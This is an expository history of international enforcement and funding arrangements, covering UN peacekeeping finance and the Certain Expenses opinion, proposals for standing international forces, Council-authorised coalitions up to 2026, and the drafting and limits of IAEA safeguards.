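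The Assembly called for a ceasefire on 2 November. Two days later it asked the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, to plan an international force to "secure and supervise" the ceasefire, with the consent of the countries concerned. This became the UN Emergency Force, which had about 6,000 soldiers at its peak. Hammarskjöld took no troops from the permanent members. He told the Assembly that it could create the force with the agreement of the contributing states but could not station it in a country without its government's consent. He described the force as more than an observer team, but not an army that would control territory.

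Britain and France withdrew by the end of the year and Israel the following March. The Assembly's resolutions gave them a face-saving reason to leave, but American pressure influenced their decision more. Traders were selling the pound heavily, and the United States would not support it until Britain stopped fighting.

Soviet troops crushed the uprising in Hungary during the same week. After another veto, the Council called a second emergency session of the Assembly, which told the Soviet Union to withdraw. Moscow ignored the demand and refused to admit UN observers. The resolutions had the same legal standing as those on Suez, but no country had comparable financial leverage over the Soviet Union, and none was prepared to fight it.

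### The bills for Suez and the Congo

Hammarskjöld had barely a week to design the Suez force and left its funding partly unsettled. Provisionally, each country that sent troops would pay for their salaries and equipment, and the UN would pay all other costs from outside its normal budget. In December 1956 the Assembly divided the first $10 million among all members on the scale it used for their regular dues. It did much the same in later years, and complaints grew. For 1960 it charged members $20 million, less whatever governments gave voluntarily.

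The Soviet Union refused to pay. *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Koretsky* (1962) quotes the explanation Soviet delegates gave in 1956. They thought setting up a force without the Security Council violated the Charter, but they abstained because Egypt, the victim, had felt compelled to accept the force. They also argued that the countries that attacked Egypt should pay for it.

The Congo operation cost far more. The country became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Its army then mutinied, Belgian troops returned and the province of Katanga declared independence. On 14 July the Council authorised Hammarskjöld to give the government military help, and the Soviet Union voted in favour. Some 3,500 UN soldiers had arrived within four days, and the force eventually grew to nearly 20,000.

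The Soviet Union turned against the operation in September, when the Congo's president dismissed Patrice Lumumba, the prime minister Moscow supported. It accused Hammarskjöld of siding with the West and vetoed a resolution backing him. The Council then called another emergency session of the General Assembly, which supported Hammarskjöld. France had never liked the operation and also refused to pay for it, although it had paid its share for Suez. It held that the Assembly could not oblige a member to fund military operations it had not accepted.

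The Assembly charged members $48.5 million for the Congo in 1960 and another $100 million, more than the UN's whole regular budget, for the first ten months of 1961. Many governments besides these two failed to pay. In *Dissenting Opinion of President Winiarski*, Winiarski (1962), the International Court's Polish president, counted 64 members that had not paid for 1960 and 35 that had; for 1961, 78 had not paid and 21 had. Some of the non-payers were poor, and some were waiting to see what others would do.

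In December 1961 the Assembly decided to sell up to $200 million in bonds, mainly to governments, and to repay them from the regular budget. On the same day it asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which is a non-binding ruling on a point of law.

### The question before the Court

Under Article 17 of the Charter, the Assembly approves the budget, and the members bear "the expenses of the Organization" in the shares the Assembly sets. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the money it had authorised for Suez and the Congo counted as such expenses. France had proposed an amendment asking the Court to consider first whether the Assembly had authorised the spending in conformity with the Charter. The Assembly rejected the amendment, but the judges decided that they could still consider the Charter as a whole.

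The International Court of Justice's *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*, published on 20 July 1962, held by nine votes to five that the costs of the UN operations in the Middle East and the Congo were UN expenses under Article 17 of the Charter. The majority first considered the word "budget" in that article. The Soviet side wanted it to mean only the administrative budget, which covers costs such as salaries and buildings. But the same article uses "administrative budgets" for the UN's specialised agencies, so the drafters could have specified an administrative budget here if they had meant one. The Assembly had also set aside money every year since 1947 for unforeseen costs of keeping the peace.

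#### What counts as "action"

On Article 11, the majority agreed that only the Council can order coercive measures against an aggressor. But they read "action" in that article to mean only coercion or enforcement. The Assembly could therefore recommend and organise a peacekeeping operation if the states concerned asked for it or consented.

Both operations passed this test. The Suez force entered Egypt with Egypt's permission. The troops in the Congo were there at the government's request and had no authority to fight any state, although by 1961 they were fighting Katanga's soldiers. The Council had also repeatedly approved the Congo operation, so the Assembly could hardly have usurped the Council's powers.

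Opponents also argued that, under the Charter, states were meant to settle the costs of military operations in their Article 43 agreements. The majority replied that Article 43 did not apply because neither operation was enforcement. Even if it did apply, they reasoned, a state negotiating an agreement could insist that the UN pay part of the cost, which the Assembly would then have to divide among members. They also rejected the claim that the Council was "impotent in the face of an emergency situation" without these agreements.

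#### The purposes of the UN

In the Certain Expenses opinion, the judges said that an expense must serve one of the purposes in Article 1 of the Charter, the first of which is to maintain peace. They presumed that the UN acts within its powers when it takes a step that appears suited to one of these purposes. A step taken by the wrong organ might be irregular, but the UN could still owe the money, just as a company can be bound by an agent who exceeded instructions.

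The Charter gives no court the final say on whether a UN decision is valid, and its drafters rejected proposals to give the International Court that role. Each organ therefore has to judge its own powers, at least in the first instance. This allows a large majority in an organ to interpret its powers broadly, which is alarming for a state that expects to be outvoted.

Under the Court's reasoning, the Assembly could charge members for the two forces because neither was meant to punish a state. Resolution 377 had been written to let the Assembly recommend going to war, but the opinion did not decide whether members would have to pay for a war it recommended.

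### The dissenting judges

The five dissenters came from Poland, the Soviet Union, France, Argentina and Peru. The governments of three of these countries opposed the charges, which may explain some of the votes, but the dissents raise serious problems.

Winiarski thought the majority had wrongly inferred the UN's powers from its purposes, which are so broad that almost any action could serve them. In his view, the Charter's drafters had deliberately given up some useful action to keep the balance of powers between the organs, most clearly in the Council's voting rules. He also asked how a recommendation could become compulsory. A state may lawfully ignore the Assembly's recommendation to send troops, so it seems odd that it must pay for the troops other states send. Since no court could annul the Assembly's decisions, he thought a loyal member might regard withholding money as "the only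 means of protesting".

The majority's answer to part of this was that a member's duty to pay comes from Article 17, which the member accepted when it joined, and does not depend on the recommendation. Legislatures also tax people who voted against the spending. But the comparison works only if the UN is enough like a state, and Winiarski recalled that the Court itself had said the UN was not a super-state.

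Koretsky, the Soviet judge, would have declined to answer the question because he considered it political. He also attacked the distinction between peacekeeping and enforcement, arguing that soldiers sent to secure a ceasefire must be ready to use force if someone breaks it, whatever the parties consented to at the start. He read the Charter as making no provision for a UN army, since even the Article 43 forces would have remained national, and said the Assembly had turned "a dangerous corner" by creating one.

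*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bustamante* gave only a conditional reply. Bustamante thought members' duty to pay depended on whether the resolutions authorizing the operations were lawful, which the Assembly had not asked the Court to examine. Even within the majority, the Greek judge Jean Spiropoulos declined to say whether the operations conformed to the Charter.

The Assembly accepted the opinion in December 1962. According to UN General Assembly records, one opponent pointed out in the committee debate that five judges had dissented and four of the nine in the majority had written separately, and said that the opinion lacked the authority its sponsors had hoped for. Some smaller debtors paid, but the Soviet Union and France did not.

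### A session without votes

The remaining sanction was Article 19, under which a member two years in arrears loses its Assembly vote unless the Assembly decides that the member fell behind for reasons beyond its control. The American government argued that this penalty was automatic and required no further political decision. The Soviet government replied that it owed nothing for operations it considered illegal, and that only a two-thirds majority could take away a member's vote.

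By late 1964 the Soviet Union owed a little over $50 million for the two operations and had passed the two-year limit. France owed about $16 million, all for the Congo, and would pass the limit on 1 January 1965. Both governments could afford these sums, which were trivial compared with their military budgets, but they refused on principle to pay.

Governments postponed the Assembly's session from September to December to look for a compromise. Secretary of State Dean Rusk met Gromyko in New York in November but could not reach one. Many delegates feared that the Soviet Union would leave the UN if it lost its vote. On 1 December, according to the UN General Assembly, Secretary-General U Thant announced an understanding that members would raise only matters they could settle without objection. This allowed the Assembly to avoid voting, so it would not have to decide which members were allowed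 to vote.

For the next eleven weeks the Assembly did very little, and it acted by consensus. It admitted Malawi, Malta and Zambia and approved enough money to keep the UN running. To fill seats on the Security Council, which normally takes a secret ballot, delegates told the Assembly's president their preferences in private. In February Albania, which had fallen out with Moscow, demanded a return to normal voting. Members held a single vote on 18 February and rejected the demand by 97 to two, with 13 abstentions. The American delegate had allowed the vote on the grounds that it was procedural and so did not raise the issue of Article 19.

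Article 19 made the penalty about as automatic as a treaty could. No state could veto it, and on the American reading it did not need a majority. But it took effect only when the Assembly voted, and the members who would have had to enforce it gave up their own votes for a session instead.

### The American retreat

By the summer of 1965, according to *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson*, the Assembly would no longer support the American position, although the Court and a large majority had once done so. Canada, which had proposed the Suez force, had withdrawn its support for applying Article 19. Britain wanted to concede more than Washington did and, in effect, not strictly apply the old resolutions on financing.

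Rusk advised against asking for a vote, because it would probably let the two debtors "off the hook" without the Assembly admitting that it had weakened its own powers. He preferred that the United States announce its own conclusion. It would stop pressing the issue but leave the debts on the books, and in future it would not feel bound to pay for major operations it objected to. He thought this would please Congress and protect the United States against a "possible ganging up by the Afro-Asian majority".

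On 16 August, Arthur Goldberg, the new American ambassador to the UN, said that the United States still believed Article 19 applied but recognised that the Assembly would not enforce it. He added that if other members could make exceptions to the duty to pay, the United States reserved the right to do the same. The Assembly returned to normal voting that September.

The Assembly had reason to hold back, because applying the penalty might have lost the UN more than it could recover. The Soviet Union would have lost its vote in the Assembly, which could only make recommendations, but kept its veto in the Security Council. It could also have stopped attending, leaving the UN with neither its money nor its cooperation. The Court could establish that the debt existed, but collecting it still depended on the same governments. Rusk's memorandum also suggests that the United States was less committed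 to compulsory payment than its speeches implied. Decolonisation had brought dozens of new members into the Assembly since 1950, and Washington could no longer assume that it would be billing others rather than being billed itself.

Article 19 still works against weaker states. Iran and Venezuela have lost their votes in recent years, and Iran had trouble paying because American sanctions obstructed the transfer.

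### Later emergency sessions

The Assembly continued to use Resolution 377 after the financing crisis, and by 2022 it had held eleven emergency special sessions, on subjects including Afghanistan, Namibia and the Palestinian territories. It made many demands and sometimes called for sanctions in these sessions, but it did not raise another army against an aggressor.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, UN members again used the procedure against a permanent member. Russia vetoed a resolution in the Council on 25 February. Two days later it voted against calling an emergency session but could not veto the decision. On 2 March the Assembly demanded, by 141 votes to five with 35 abstentions, that Russia withdraw. In April the Assembly suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, and in November it recommended creating a register of the damage.

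Suspension from the Human Rights Council was a real but mild penalty that the Assembly could impose by itself. Governments imposed the heavy sanctions on Russia individually or through the European Union, and many that had voted for the March resolution imposed none. A large majority can isolate a state diplomatically and make it easier for others to justify helping the victim, but the majority against Russia did not get its troops out of Ukraine.

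### Unpaid dues in 2026

The United States has since become the UN's largest debtor, partly because of American law. Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026) explains that Congress capped the country's share of peacekeeping costs at 25 per cent in 1994, while the UN currently charges it 26.15 per cent. The Trump administration has also delayed or stopped payments to several parts of the UN and is withdrawing from more than 30 UN bodies.

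In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned members of "imminent financial collapse", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The UN had already cut its regular budget for the year by about 7 per cent, to $3.45 billion, and abolished some 2,900 posts (*The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*, 2026). In July its finance chief said there was no cash beyond August. The United States then owed about $2 billion from previous years, and China still owed about $430 million for the current one, according to The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026).

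A UN rule made the shortage worse by requiring the organization to credit unspent money back to members, even when the money was unspent only because members had not paid. The Assembly's budget committee agreed to end this practice, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*. The change slowed the loss of cash but brought in no new money.

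The US government told Congress that it intended to pay $725 million, and it seems to have done so. Legis1 put the American debt to the regular budget at $2.04 billion on 30 April, and by 30 September it had fallen to $1.31 billion. But the peacekeeping debt rose from $2.25 billion to $2.95 billion over the same period, so the total hardly changed. In October, *India flags UN financial crisis as budget arrears hit $1.46 billion* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reported that all members together owed $1.46 billion to the regular budget and $4.1 billion for peacekeeping. The United States therefore owed about nine-tenths of the first sum and seven-tenths of the second.

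Withholding money is a cruder check on the UN than the veto, since it affects operations the debtor supports as well as those it dislikes. But a state can do it without a vote or a public explanation, and it can weaken a mission after the Security Council has approved it. In October 2025, UN officials said they would have to send home about a quarter of their peacekeepers for lack of funds. States without a veto can withhold money too, but only the largest contributors can do this much damage alone.

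The American debt is now close to the Article 19 limit of two years' contributions. At 2026 rates, the United States owes about $770 million a year to the regular budget and $1.3 billion for peacekeeping, or roughly $4.2 billion over two years. Its debt is $4.26 billion. The actual limit is probably somewhat higher, because the 2025 budgets were larger. If the debt passes the limit, the Assembly will have to decide whether to suspend the United States' vote, the penalty it once sought against the Soviet Union.

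## Plans for standing international forces and the coalitions used instead, 1948–2026

The UN assembled its forces for Suez and the Congo within days by asking governments for troops after each crisis had begun. Officials, scholars and a few governments have wanted international bodies to have soldiers ready before a crisis. Their plans ranged from 800 lightly armed guards to a world army stronger than any state. The only planned force ever deployed was a brigade of troops lent by governments.

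### Trygve Lie's guards

Trygve Lie, the UN's first Secretary-General, suggested a guard force to American officials over lunch on 25 May 1948, ten days into the first Arab–Israeli war. *Creation of a United Nations Security Guard*, a position paper from the United States Mission to the United Nations that summer, records that he was thinking of 1,000 to 5,000 men, mostly from small countries, costing six to eight million dollars. They would protect UN missions, watch over polling stations, and perhaps carry out a Security Council decision to stop local fighting. The Americans liked the idea but wanted only 300 to 500 lightly armed men, with no connection to Article 43.

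The United Nations (1948) issued Lie's formal proposal on 28 September, eleven days after gunmen killed its mediator in Palestine, Folke Bernadotte. The proposal was closer to the American version. Lie asked for 300 permanent guards and 500 reservists, who would live at home and train regularly. They would be UN staff, wear UN uniforms and cost up to $4 million. But they could enter a country only with its consent, could not arrest anyone and could not take part in enforcement under Article 42.

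The American paper had suggested that Moscow might support the guard, because Moscow wanted Russian soldiers among those protecting the mediator. But at the United Nations' *Two Hundredth Plenary Meeting* (1949) in April, Yakov Malik opposed it, pointing to the guards' automatic weapons and four armoured cars and arguing that the Charter let only the Security Council have armed forces. He probably objected more to who would control the guard than to its size, because Moscow had a veto in the Council but none over the Secretary-General's staff. That November the Assembly approved a Field Service of up to 300 people, normally unarmed, to run radios, drive vehicles and look after UN property.

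Lie tried again during the Korean War, proposing a UN "Legion". By October 1952, according to the newspaper report *U.N. Volunteer Reserve*, he had decided the Legion was unworkable and was instead proposing a reserve of up to 60,000 volunteers. The Collective Measures Committee recommended more study, and the plan went no further.

### The European Defence Community

Six European governments came much closer to creating a common army, though it was meant to defend its members rather than punish them. In September 1950 the United States pressed its allies to rearm West Germany. The French premier, René Pleven, responded in October by proposing a European army in which Germans could serve without West Germany having its own army. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty for a European Defence Community on 27 May 1952.

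The treaty provided for about 40 divisions of some 13,000 men each, in a common uniform. Divisions would be national, but the corps above them would combine several nationalities. A nine-member Commissariat would recruit, equip and administer the troops from a common budget, and NATO's supreme commander would direct them in wartime. The member governments kept control of the money, since their ministers had to agree unanimously on the size of the budget. They gave up more control over the soldiers; France, for example, could keep separate forces for its colonies but would have needed the NATO commander's agreement to move troops from the European army to a colonial war.

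Every signatory except France and Italy ratified the treaty, and Italy was waiting for France. On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 to drop the treaty without debating its text. Communists and Gaullists voted together against it. Many deputies did not want to see German soldiers again so soon, or to merge the French army into a body that Britain would not join. The Soviet threat also seemed less urgent after Stalin's death and the Korean armistice in 1953. Pleven had designed his plan to prevent West Germany from having a national army, but by May 1955 the country was in NATO with permission to build one.

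France proposed a common force in 1919, 1932 and 1950, each time to contain Germany. Its partners accepted the 1950 proposal, and French deputies then had to decide whether to put their own army under the same rules.

### World police for a disarmed world

The American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn published the most detailed plan for a world police force in their 1958 book *World Peace Through World Law*. They wanted every country to disarm completely and the UN to keep between 200,000 and 600,000 full-time volunteers, with a part-time reserve about two to three times as large. To stop any country from dominating the force, no more than 3 per cent of its members could come from one nation. Five officers from smaller countries would command it, under an executive council whose members had no veto. The UN would pay for this and its other work from national taxes, up to 2 per cent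 of world output.

No government adopted the plan. It required a revised UN Charter, which any permanent member of the Security Council could block by refusing to ratify.

President John F. Kennedy proposed a less detailed version to the General Assembly on 25 September 1961. Under the American programme, *Freedom from War*, countries would disarm in three stages. The UN would set up a peace force in the second stage and strengthen it in the third until no state could challenge it. A fuller outline in April 1962 still left the force's size, command and funding to be agreed later. The Soviet Union wanted national contingents under the Security Council, commanded jointly by Western, communist and neutral officers. The two governments never settled this because they could not first agree on inspection or the order of disarmament. They turned to smaller measures, such as the partial nuclear test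 ban of 1963.

### Schelling's question

The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, asked how such a force would fight. He addressed the question in *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963) and in related writings of 1962 and 1966.

Schelling reasoned that the United States and the Soviet Union would give up their nuclear weapons only if something else protected them from each other. The international force therefore had to be able to defeat either of them, because if it could handle only small countries, the great powers would still have to deter each other. Some planners hoped for a force strong enough to beat any group of aggressors but too weak to impose its will on the whole world. Schelling thought nobody could calculate such a balance, even with the weapons of Napoleon's time.

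He then considered how the force might stop a great power from attacking or rearming, and found a serious drawback in each method:

- **Defending frontiers.** This would take a huge army with permanent bases wherever war seemed likely, or else nuclear weapons, which would devastate the country they were defending.
- **Threatening to bomb.** The force could easily acquire nuclear weapons, but few would believe it would use them on the cities of a government that had openly left the treaty and begun building weapons for its own defence. That government could also threaten the countries where the force had its bases and factories.
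- **Invading quickly.** Paratroops might seize a capital and stop mobilisation. This was a more believable threat, but it would give the force an almost bloodless way to take over any government. It would also require speed and secrecy, which leave little room for political checks.

It was also unclear when the force should act. Schelling imagined an American party that campaigned for rearmament and won. The force could intervene when Congress took up the proposal, or wait until the factories started work, when it might be too late.

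The central question was therefore who would control the force. A force that can defeat any state is in effect a world government, and whoever commands it can command everyone. Schelling deliberately left open who that would be. He noted that a distrustful authority might have its generals take command on alternate days, as Rome did when Hannibal invaded. He thought people who wanted an international bureaucracy to enforce decisions were longing for government without politics. Countries on the losing side would plot to overthrow the force, and civil wars would replace international ones.

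Clark and Sohn had tried to keep the force under control with quotas, commanders from small countries and an elected council. These would have made the force harder to misuse, but a council that must deliberate is poorly suited to ordering a surprise landing. Schelling did not prove the problem insoluble, since many national governments control armies that no province could resist. But they do so through courts, elections and loyalties that took generations to develop, and a new world authority would have to start without them.

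His argument does not rule out a smaller force for smaller wars. But such a force would not protect the great powers from each other, so they would have little reason to disarm for it.

### Boutros-Ghali and the pledges for Rwanda

The end of the Cold War revived more modest plans for UN forces. In *An Agenda for Peace*, published in June 1992, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali argued that the old obstacles to Article 43 agreements should no longer prevail. He asked the Security Council to open negotiations, but conceded that the resulting forces might never be able to face a major army with sophisticated weapons. Since he did not expect them soon, he also proposed "peace-enforcement units" to restore broken ceasefires. These units would be volunteers from national armies, more heavily armed than peacekeepers and under the Secretary-General's command.

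Levin reports that Russia was the permanent member most enthusiastic about Article 43, perhaps because it hoped to restrain the United States. The American and British governments did not publicly support the idea. The Council never opened negotiations, and in 1997 it removed the subject from its list of pending matters, according to a United Nations digest of the Council's practice.

American politicians had briefly been more open to a smaller force. In 1992 Bill Clinton, then a presidential candidate, suggested exploring a UN rapid deployment force, and the former president Ronald Reagan called for a standing "army of conscience". But opinion in Congress turned against UN operations after 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Somalia in October 1993, even though they were under American command. In May 1994 Clinton's administration declared that it "does not support a standing U.N. army",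 according to the Congressional Research Service's *A U.N. Rapid Reaction Force?* The administration feared losing flexibility in its own military planning. The research service added that Congress might lose influence over peacekeeping, and that the United States might have to provide much of the money and the transport aircraft.

The UN turned instead to standby arrangements, under which governments told it what troops they could provide within seven days to four weeks but could still refuse to send them. In 1994, extremists in Rwanda's government and army organised the killing of some 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi. The Council first cut its small mission there, then decided on 17 May to expand it to 5,500 troops. Boutros-Ghali reported in January 1995 that none of the 19 governments that had by then promised to keep troops on standby agreed to send any. In late July, after the killing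 had largely ended, the mission still had only about 550 soldiers.

Some African governments outside the standby system did offer infantry, but their soldiers needed vehicles and equipment that richer countries were slow to supply. France moved much faster. The Council authorised a French-led operation on 22 June, and the first troops crossed the border the next day. France had armed the Rwandan government before the genocide, and critics accused it of letting some of the killers escape through the zone it controlled. It had the soldiers, the aircraft and a strong interest of its own in acting, which the states that had made pledges evidently lacked.

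Boutros-Ghali responded with a plan for a rapid reaction force of battalions that would stay in their own countries but train to common standards. He admitted that it would be complicated and expensive. Some members of the UN's peacekeeping committee objected that using the force in civil wars would erode sovereignty, according to *Special Committee calls for careful study of 'rapid reaction force'*. The Security Council did not mention the plan in its reply and asked for better standby arrangements. By May 1995, the Congressional Research Service found, 41 countries were willing to take part in these arrangements, with perhaps 75,000 troops between them. Only Jordan and Denmark had signed formal agreements, which did not oblige them to send anyone.

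### The standby brigade

Denmark and six other countries tried to make the pledges more useful by organising them in advance. In December 1996 they founded the Multinational Standby High Readiness Brigade (SHIRBRIG), with a permanent headquarters near Copenhagen. It was to have 4,000 to 5,000 troops, ready to deploy within 15 to 30 days for up to six months. Members paid for the headquarters and kept their units at home, and each still decided case by case whether to take part in a mission.

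SHIRBRIG's largest mission began in late 2000, when its headquarters and several units helped start a UN operation between Ethiopia and Eritrea. Later it mostly sent planners and headquarters staff, including to Liberia and Sudan. Its members were increasingly committed in Afghanistan and to the European Union's rapid-response units, and too few would promise troops for UN work, so they closed the brigade in June 2009. SHIRBRIG showed that countries could start a mission faster by preparing a common headquarters, but this preparation did not make them more willing to take part.

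Campaigners have since returned to Lie's idea of recruiting individuals. Herro (2018) describes a proposed UN Emergency Peace Service. The service, which has not been created, would have its own personnel and so would not depend on governments to release contingents.

### What states chose instead

Since 1990 the Security Council has relied mainly on authorised coalitions when it wanted substantial force used, and has largely left command, funding and the timing of withdrawal to the participating states.

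The Gulf War set the pattern. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Later that month, the Council authorised ships to enforce sanctions and asked the navies to use the Military Staff Committee as appropriate. On 29 November it voted 12 to two, with China abstaining, to authorise states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not withdrawn by 15 January. That resolution did not mention the committee. The United States had opposed putting the allied forces under the committee, according to Levin, and an American general led most of the coalition. Other countries, chiefly Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany, paid some $54 billion of the war's cost of about $61 billion.

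The Council had very little control once the fighting started. Its resolution set no end date, so any permanent member could have vetoed an attempt to withdraw permission to use force. President George H. W. Bush decided when to end the fighting, which stopped on 28 February 1991. The method worked because the strongest military power wanted Iraq out of Kuwait and no permanent member was prepared to protect Iraq.

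The Council has often set time limits since then, as it did for two forces it authorised in 2025. In Haiti, gangs controlled most of the capital, and a Kenyan-led police mission had never reached its planned strength. On 30 September the Council voted to replace the mission with a Gang Suppression Force of up to 5,550 people, with China, Russia and Pakistan abstaining. A group of partner governments directs the force. Voluntary contributions pay for its personnel, while a UN office provides supplies and transport, funded by members' compulsory dues.

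A year later, the American embassy publicised an airlift of 600 tons of equipment, but troop numbers lagged far behind, according to The Rio Times' *Haiti Anti-Gang Force Gets 600-Ton Airlift* (2026). A Haitian Times article that Carroll (2026) reposted in *Bullets Flying in every Direction in Haiti* lists six forces fighting the gangs that November, including Haiti's roughly 10,000 police, Salvadoran troops and a task force led by a private military contractor. Haiti's government wants help and no permanent member has blocked it, but too few countries are willing to send people.

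In Gaza, the obstacle was getting troops into the territory. On 17 November 2025 the Council authorised an International Stabilization Force to help disarm Hamas, protect civilians and secure aid, with Russia and China abstaining. It placed the force under the Board of Peace, led by President Donald Trump, until the end of 2027, with voluntary funding. By November 2026 Indonesia, Morocco, Kazakhstan, Kosovo, Uganda and Albania had said they were willing to take part (Cregor, 2026, *Israel approves deployment of first 250 foreign troops in Gaza*).

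Israel has no seat on the Security Council, but its army controlled entry to Gaza. On 29 November its caretaker government approved a first deployment of the International Stabilization Force under a narrower mandate than the Council's, according to Reuters' *Israel approves limited International Stabilization Force mission to enter Gaza* (2026). Its foreign ministry said the force's only task would be to disarm Hamas. On 3 December the American general in command said that up to 500 people would enter an Israeli-controlled area within 60 days, according to Cornwell's *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says* (2026). They plan to build a base in Rafah, in the south, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Gaza gears up for 1st deployment of int’l force*.

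Israel acted only under American pressure, so the force's progress seems to have depended more on the United States, its chief sponsor, than on the Council's permission. The United States may also want an alternative to the Council. The Board of Peace's charter does not confine it to Gaza, and AFP's *Gaza peace board eyes next steps after Israel OKs pilot force* (2026) notes concern that Trump wants it to rival the UN.

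## How the IAEA was built without power to punish, 1953–1990

By 1953 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had atomic bombs, and none was willing to hand its plants to an international owner, as the American plan of 1946 had proposed. On 8 December President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more limited plan to the UN General Assembly. Governments with stocks of uranium and fissionable material would give some to a new agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful uses, especially electricity, while countries would own the reactors they built.

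According to the State Department's confidential *History of IAEA Negotiations* from October 1956, Eisenhower thought the great virtue of the plan in his 1953 Atoms for Peace speech was that it could begin without the suspicion that any system of worldwide inspection would arouse. He did not explicitly mention safeguards in the speech, though the agency that grew out of it is now known mainly for its inspectors.

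### Bargaining over the Statute

In a note to the Americans in April 1954, Molotov argued that the donations would be too small to reduce anyone's stock of bombs, and that power reactors would produce more weapon material, as the American consultants had warned in 1946. The United States replied that it could devise ways to prevent diversion, and began drafting a statute with seven friendly countries. The Soviet Union at first insisted on a pledge never to use nuclear weapons, but it dropped that condition in November and joined the talks in July 1955, offering 50 kilograms of fissionable material.

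American officials had similar worries in private. In *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, David Fischer recounts that John Hall of the US Atomic Energy Commission asked whether the country should stop promoting reactors abroad if nobody could guarantee effective safeguards. Hall thought not, because other suppliers who cared less about bombs would step in. Fischer helped negotiate the Statute and then worked for the agency for more than twenty years, so he is well informed but hardly detached.

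In early 1956 the United States proposed detailed safeguards, which its officials considered the minimum condition for supplying the agency with nuclear material. India led the opposition. Its delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected to a clause that would let the agency hold any plutonium a country had no immediate use for. He said this would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna", meaning the Board of Governors, dominate the countries that received aid. India also complained that countries with their own uranium would escape controls that importers had to accept. If safeguards followed the material through every later generation of fuel, a country that accepted help once would never be free of them.

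Several developing countries likened the safeguards to colonialism. France, which resented American efforts to keep it from building a bomb, joined India in opposing safeguards on natural uranium. The Soviet delegate, Georgy Zarubin, said the agency should impose no control that infringed a country's sovereignty. He also argued, as quoted in Bechhoefer and Stein's *Atoms for Peace* (1957), that controls would make sense only alongside a ban on the bomb, and only if they also applied to the countries giving aid. Zarubin had a point about fairness, but the Soviet government gave no sign of opening its own plants either.

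The United States, with British and Canadian support, kept most of its text. India won a phrase limiting the agency's rights to those relevant to a particular project, and a French and Swiss compromise settled the dispute over plutonium. India planned to use natural uranium in a reactor called CIRUS, and in 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor. CIRUS was not under the agency's safeguards, so the Board had no breach to report. Canada, which had supplied the reactor, imposed the penalty by cutting off nuclear aid.

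Thailand proposed adding a clause that allowed the agency to safeguard any of a state's nuclear activities if the state asked. The more cynical delegates thought this naive because they doubted that any sane government would ask. Fischer thinks the Americans inspired the clause. It later gave the agency a legal basis for inspecting whole countries, but only at their request.

### Article XII on paper

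Article XII of the IAEA Statute lets the agency examine the design of a plant, demand its operating records and approve the method a country uses to extract plutonium from spent fuel. Inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material, and to anyone whose job involves the material. The government may send officials with them, as long as the officials do not delay the inspectors.

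As Bechhoefer and Stein explained, a country takes on its main obligations when it signs an agreement for a particular project, not when it joins the agency. They also saw that the great powers could defeat the system by supplying other countries directly on easier terms. The United States already had about 40 direct agreements by early 1957. It wrote similar safeguards into the newer ones, but many members of Congress preferred direct supply because it let them decide who received American material. Few countries therefore used the bank that Eisenhower had imagined. According to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace*, a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency, the IAEA took two years to hire its first inspector and made its first inspection in 1962.

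Article XII also sets out what should follow a violation:

1. The inspectors report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board.
2. If the Board finds a violation, it calls on the state to put it right at once.
3. The Board reports the violation to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.
4. If the state does not correct it within a reasonable time, the agency can turn to its own penalties: cutting off aid, recalling materials and equipment, and suspending a persistent violator's membership rights.

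The Soviet Union had proposed the link to the Security Council. Fischer points out that the link would let Moscow use its veto, which Baruch had tried to prevent.

### Why the agency's sanctions hurt little

The drafters chose these penalties for an agency they expected to be a major supplier. In practice, few of its projects involved large plants or much nuclear material. It arranged power reactors for only two countries, Mexico and Yugoslavia, and Fischer calls its part in these deals purely formal. For political reasons, both governments wanted the paperwork to distance them from the real supplier, and the manufacturer sent the fuel directly to them. In most countries, the agency had supplied almost nothing that the Board could recall.

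Article XII also lets the Board direct other members to stop their aid, which could hurt a country much more. But the Board could not make a supplier obey, and a supplier that wanted to stop could do so without being told, as Canada did in 1974. The Board also could not send anyone to collect a reactor if its owner refused to return it.

A suspended member would lose its votes but could keep its nuclear plants. Suspension also proved awkward to use, as members learned in a case that did not involve a safeguards violation. In June 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under safeguards, and the General Conference cut off Israel's technical aid. The next year a motion to suspend Israel fell short of the required two-thirds, so Israel's critics persuaded a narrow majority to reject its delegation's credentials instead. Although this penalty was symbolic, the United States, the agency's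 largest contributor, walked out and withheld its dues until the agency confirmed that Israel could take part.

### The agreement for the Non-Proliferation Treaty

After France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, safeguards on individual plants no longer seemed enough. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. An IAEA committee wrote the model agreement for these safeguards, INFCIRC/153, in 1970 and 1971. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints it.

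The new agreement covered far more plants than Article XII had, but gave inspectors less freedom inside them. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and declares them to the agency. Inspectors check the accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. On routine inspections they may see only the records and the "strategic points" that the state and the agency have agreed on in advance.

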